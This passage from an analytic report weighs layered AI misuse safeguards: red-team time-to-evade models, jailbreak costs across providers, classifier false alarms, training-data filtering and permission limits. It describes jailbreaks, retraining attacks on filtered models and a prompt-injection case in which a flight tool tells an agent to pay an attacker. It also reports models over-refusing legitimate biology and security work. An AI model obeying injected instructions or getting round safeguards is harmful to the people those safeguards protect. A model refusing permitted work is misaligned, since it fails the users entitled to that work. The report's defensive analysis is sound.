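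The developer first hires a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long the testers spend evading the safeguards. When testers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their total. It doesn't ban them, because they would then spend much of the test opening new accounts. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

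Let E(r) be the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, including the time lost to bans. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day if there were no safeguards. The model assumes that safeguards delay an attacker without changing what the attacker eventually learns, so

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q),

where p_with(t) and p_without(t) are the chances of causing the harm after t days with and without safeguards. The expected annual harm is then

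a × D × ∫ p_with(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. To find the harm that the AI system adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected if the system didn't exist.

Suppose a project needs 100 requests and a novice makes five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. Finding a jailbreak adds ten days, and ten bans add two days each, for a total of 50. If the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 days, the share who last long enough to finish falls from 37% to 8%. If the novice can buy a universal jailbreak in one day and is banned only twice, the total is 25 days, and 29% last long enough.

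Because the price of a ready-made jailbreak matters so much, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example searches forums and black markets for them, buys any that a novice might afford, and adds them to the training data for its filters. This is a sensible way to account for shared jailbreaks, but Clymer and colleagues assume that such a market exists and don't measure its prices.

The imaginary developer also promises to fix its safeguards, or restrict access, within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed time to carry out their projects. They acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on illustrative inputs. The simulation also assumes that the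 jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, which seems optimistic if the news is public.

Monitoring, bans and patches work best against slow attempts at misuse. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, and they say a safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. They leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly to patch.

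## What do extra layers cost, and what are the alternatives?

When a few answers can do serious harm, bans and patches may come too late, and the natural response is to put another filter in front of the model. But every filter also blocks people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose each of three filters wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. If their errors are independent, together they block

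1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%,

or about 3%. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 1%. A developer who chooses filters that differ, in order to catch more attacks, will therefore probably get more false alarms as well.

The false-alarm rate matters more in long jobs. An AI agent that sends 50 requests has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm if the rate is 1%, and a 78% chance if it is 3%. Harmful requests are also rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, three filters that catch it will block about 297 legitimate requests as well.

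A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking a request only when at least two of the three filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, this cuts the share of harmless requests blocked from 3% to 0.03%. But if each filter misses one attack in five, the share of attacks that get through rises from 0.8% to 10.4%.

### Who pays for false alarms

Anthropic cut its classifiers' refusal rate on ordinary traffic from 0.38% to 0.05%. That is an average, so the rate could be much higher for a small group of users. If professional biology made up one in a thousand requests and all the false alarms fell there, the classifiers would block half of those requests.

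Much of the burden has fallen on biologists. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

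Security researchers face similar limits. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), bug bounty work and exploit development until it can restrict them to people it trusts. It allows debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. OpenAI found that, with its standard safeguards on, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real.

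In biology, Astra's refusal training made it safer but slightly less helpful. In OpenAI's own test, Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of severe requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. OpenAI also warns that some of the high scores on jailbreak tests of its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Users find a safeguard's mistakes harder to accept when the safeguard is hidden. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Fable 5 hidden safeguards against developing frontier language models. After AI researchers criticised this, the company apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

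### Computing power and delay

The cost of running a filter depends largely on how much traffic it reads. In one version of the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a small classifier screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a classifier roughly three times as expensive. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on every exchange. Replacing it with a probe removed most of the cost, because a probe reuses signals that the main model already computes.

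Delay is harder to assess. When OpenAI pauses an answer for a second check, a false alarm makes the user wait even if the answer eventually arrives. The Astra system card doesn't give the length of these pauses. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions avoids this delay by running alongside the agent, but OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost".

Testing also takes compute. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting those used by the models that wrote the attacks.

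### The case against more layers

A developer might do better to spend the money on one strong layer than on several. Anthropic's results give this some support. A single classifier that checked the question and answer together did better than a pair that checked them separately, although it cost more to run.

Anthropic later combined a probe with an external classifier, and the combination did better than either alone. Timm and colleagues warn against relying on text filters alone, because attackers can often get past them with disguised or indirect wording.

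Extra spending should usually go to whatever catches attacks that the present layers miss, which may mean improving an old layer rather than adding a new one. In the earlier example, each layer stops four attempts in five, but one attempt in ten exploits a weakness that all the layers share. Adding a third layer lowers the attacker's success rate only from 11.1% to 10.1%. Keeping two layers and halving their shared weakness lowers it to 7.4%, without a third set of false alarms.

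A second objection is that complexity creates new faults. One example is the bug that let users receive extra text after Anthropic's output classifier had flagged an answer. Coverage can also vary between products. OpenAI's agent monitor doesn't cover Astra in one of the company's developer interfaces, and in another it can't link certain requests into a single history or pause the conversation automatically.

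Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, defend layering because no current safeguard comes with a formal guarantee. Their proposed design pairs a component that learns what data to share with a firewall that follows fixed rules, so that a mistake by the learning component doesn't break a hard limit. This reduces the damage from a fault, but the firewall can have bugs too. Zhang and colleagues also concede that people tend to reject or switch off security measures that are too burdensome. False alarms are therefore a security problem, because they can lead users to disable the layer that raises them.

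The third objection is that extra layers can create false confidence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern (seven categories) and how quickly the attack takes effect (four). Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. Chu also argues that a control on one part can't detect an attack confined to another. Adding safeguards to the chat window may therefore do nothing about a malicious instruction in an agent's long-term memory.

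Chu sorted the papers alone, and the survey leaves out defences that companies haven't published, so the exact number of gaps is uncertain. The finding bears more on where to put layers than on whether to have them, and Chu recommends combinations of defences for seven types of attack. Developers can guard against false confidence by listing the routes an attacker could take, noting which safeguard covers each, and attacking the assembled system.

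### When the attacker can change models

No company can fix the whole problem by improving its own product. In FAR.AI's test, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, against an estimated minimum of $14,000 for Anthropic's Fable 5. If Anthropic had raised that minimum to $140,000, an attacker willing to use Grok would still have paid under $300. FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach.

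Switching to a weaker model does hinder an attacker if that model can't do the job. This is why Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the attacker beyond other available tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects it. A company's safeguards therefore matter most for abilities that only its model has, and they matter less as other models catch up.

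An attacker who tries several companies' models gives each company a chance to notice the attack. But each company counts suspicious requests from zero unless the companies share what they have seen.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all frontier models, under which developers would deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that known or easily found versions of a set of common jailbreaks can't reliably produce usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a publicly described defence that other developers already use. It suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public contracts, use it to decide which models to test, and refer to it in international negotiations.

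This is a sensible minimum standard, and it puts pressure on the developers whose safeguards lag. But FAR.AI hasn't shown that adding the recommended defences to Grok or Gemini would bring them up to the level of the others, which took more than a year of work to reach. A contract would also need to define words like "reasonable" and "easily found" more precisely. A developer could train against the listed attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, although FAR.AI has kept some attacks private and plans to update the list. The first version covers only fixed attacks, not the adaptive ones that experts used to jailbreak GPT-5.6.

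The standard is voluntary, and Anthropic wants governments to replace it with security regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The company would gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, because developers can ignore a voluntary standard.

Such a standard is even harder to apply to models with public weights. Users can remove the filters and refusals, and nobody can recall the copies, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

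### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist misuse better if it had never been trained on dangerous material. A language model extracted a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to discard it. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two and didn't need the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version had no classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms.

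The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. On one format of a biothreat knowledge test, the models scored no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

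That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, so computing power is no barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be good training data, which could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars to assemble.

When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it used the passage easily, so a model that can search the web may recover what its training left out. They therefore added circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal signals when it processes harmful material. Models with both defences resisted using the passages and did best across the attacks overall. When circuit-breaking was used alone, even further training on harmless text soon undid it. No model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

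Filtering training data helps against quick jailbreaks because no prompt can extract a fact that the model never learned and can't look up or work out. But the study used small models and multiple-choice questions, and a more capable model might reconstruct missing facts from what it still knows. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, so it would probably be much harder to filter out than facts about pathogens.

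### Reserving capabilities for vetted users

A provider can also keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people it has vetted. OpenAI does this for security work through its Daybreak Blue programme. With that access, Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits rises from 2.4% to 92%, and its rate for authorised attack exercises from 7.4% to 76.9%. The programme doesn't remove every limit, as Astra still fully completes only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists a similar route to less restrictive safeguards.

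Vetting makes false alarms much less of a problem for those who qualify, but it does little for a student or independent researcher who can't get approval. An attacker can also steal an approved account. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. It planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before opening them to more defenders.

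Vetted access doesn't by itself make the public version harder to jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would reach the abilities that Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the dangerous knowledge out of its model and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains the material. A public user who jailbroke the model would then find much less to extract.

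### Limiting what the application can do

Designers who limit a model's permissions assume that it will sometimes do what an attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues follow Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) in giving each part of a system only the access it needs and checking every use of that access. In their design, a permanent agent keeps the user's personal details and never deals directly with outside services. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which receives only the necessary data and disappears when the task ends.

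Their example is a travel agent whose flight-search tool returns a hidden instruction to pay an attacker $500. If the temporary agent has no permission to make payments, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction. An agent that buys the ticket must be able to pay, but the developer can cap the amount and restrict the recipient.

Zhang and colleagues assume an honest user and a malicious outsider, so their design addresses prompt injection more directly than jailbreaks. The same permission limits still help when the user is the attacker, because a jailbroken customer-service agent can't reveal records it has no access to. They don't help when the harm lies in the text itself, as with weapon instructions.

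### What the developer of an application controls

A developer building on a commercial model controls only some of the layers, while one using an open-weight model controls more but starts with less protection.

| Safeguard | On a commercial model | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and refusals | Provider | Original developer, though later training can change them |
| Built-in classifiers and probes | Provider | Absent unless the application's developer adds them |
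| System prompt and extra filters | Application's developer | Application's developer |
| Tool permissions and human approval | Application's developer | Application's developer |
| User accounts and logs | Shared with the provider | Application's developer |

If the model may fail within a few queries, permissions should be the first defence for any application that can take actions. RedAgent's results on GPT-4 imply a success rate of about 27% per query. A filter that independently stopped 80% of those successes would cut the rate to 5.4%, but an attacker with 50 attempts would still have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent can't use a permission it doesn't have, however many jailbreaks succeed, as long as the permission check itself holds.

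If the application does need a dangerous permission, a person should approve any irreversible action. The next priority is separate accounts and logs for each user, with user identifiers passed on to the provider. Extra filters are worth adding if they catch something the provider's filters miss and the developer has measured how many real customers they block. The last priority is safety wording in the system prompt, which takes little effort to add to the other measures.

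A chatbot that only produces text has few permissions to remove. Its developer's most important decision is which model to use, followed by output filtering and limits on repeated attempts. A well-defended model also has practical drawbacks. Anthropic blocks some requests to its Fable models without providing an alternative answer. A weaker model answers many of the other blocked requests, and the developer has to test the application with that model too, because some legitimate customers will be using it.
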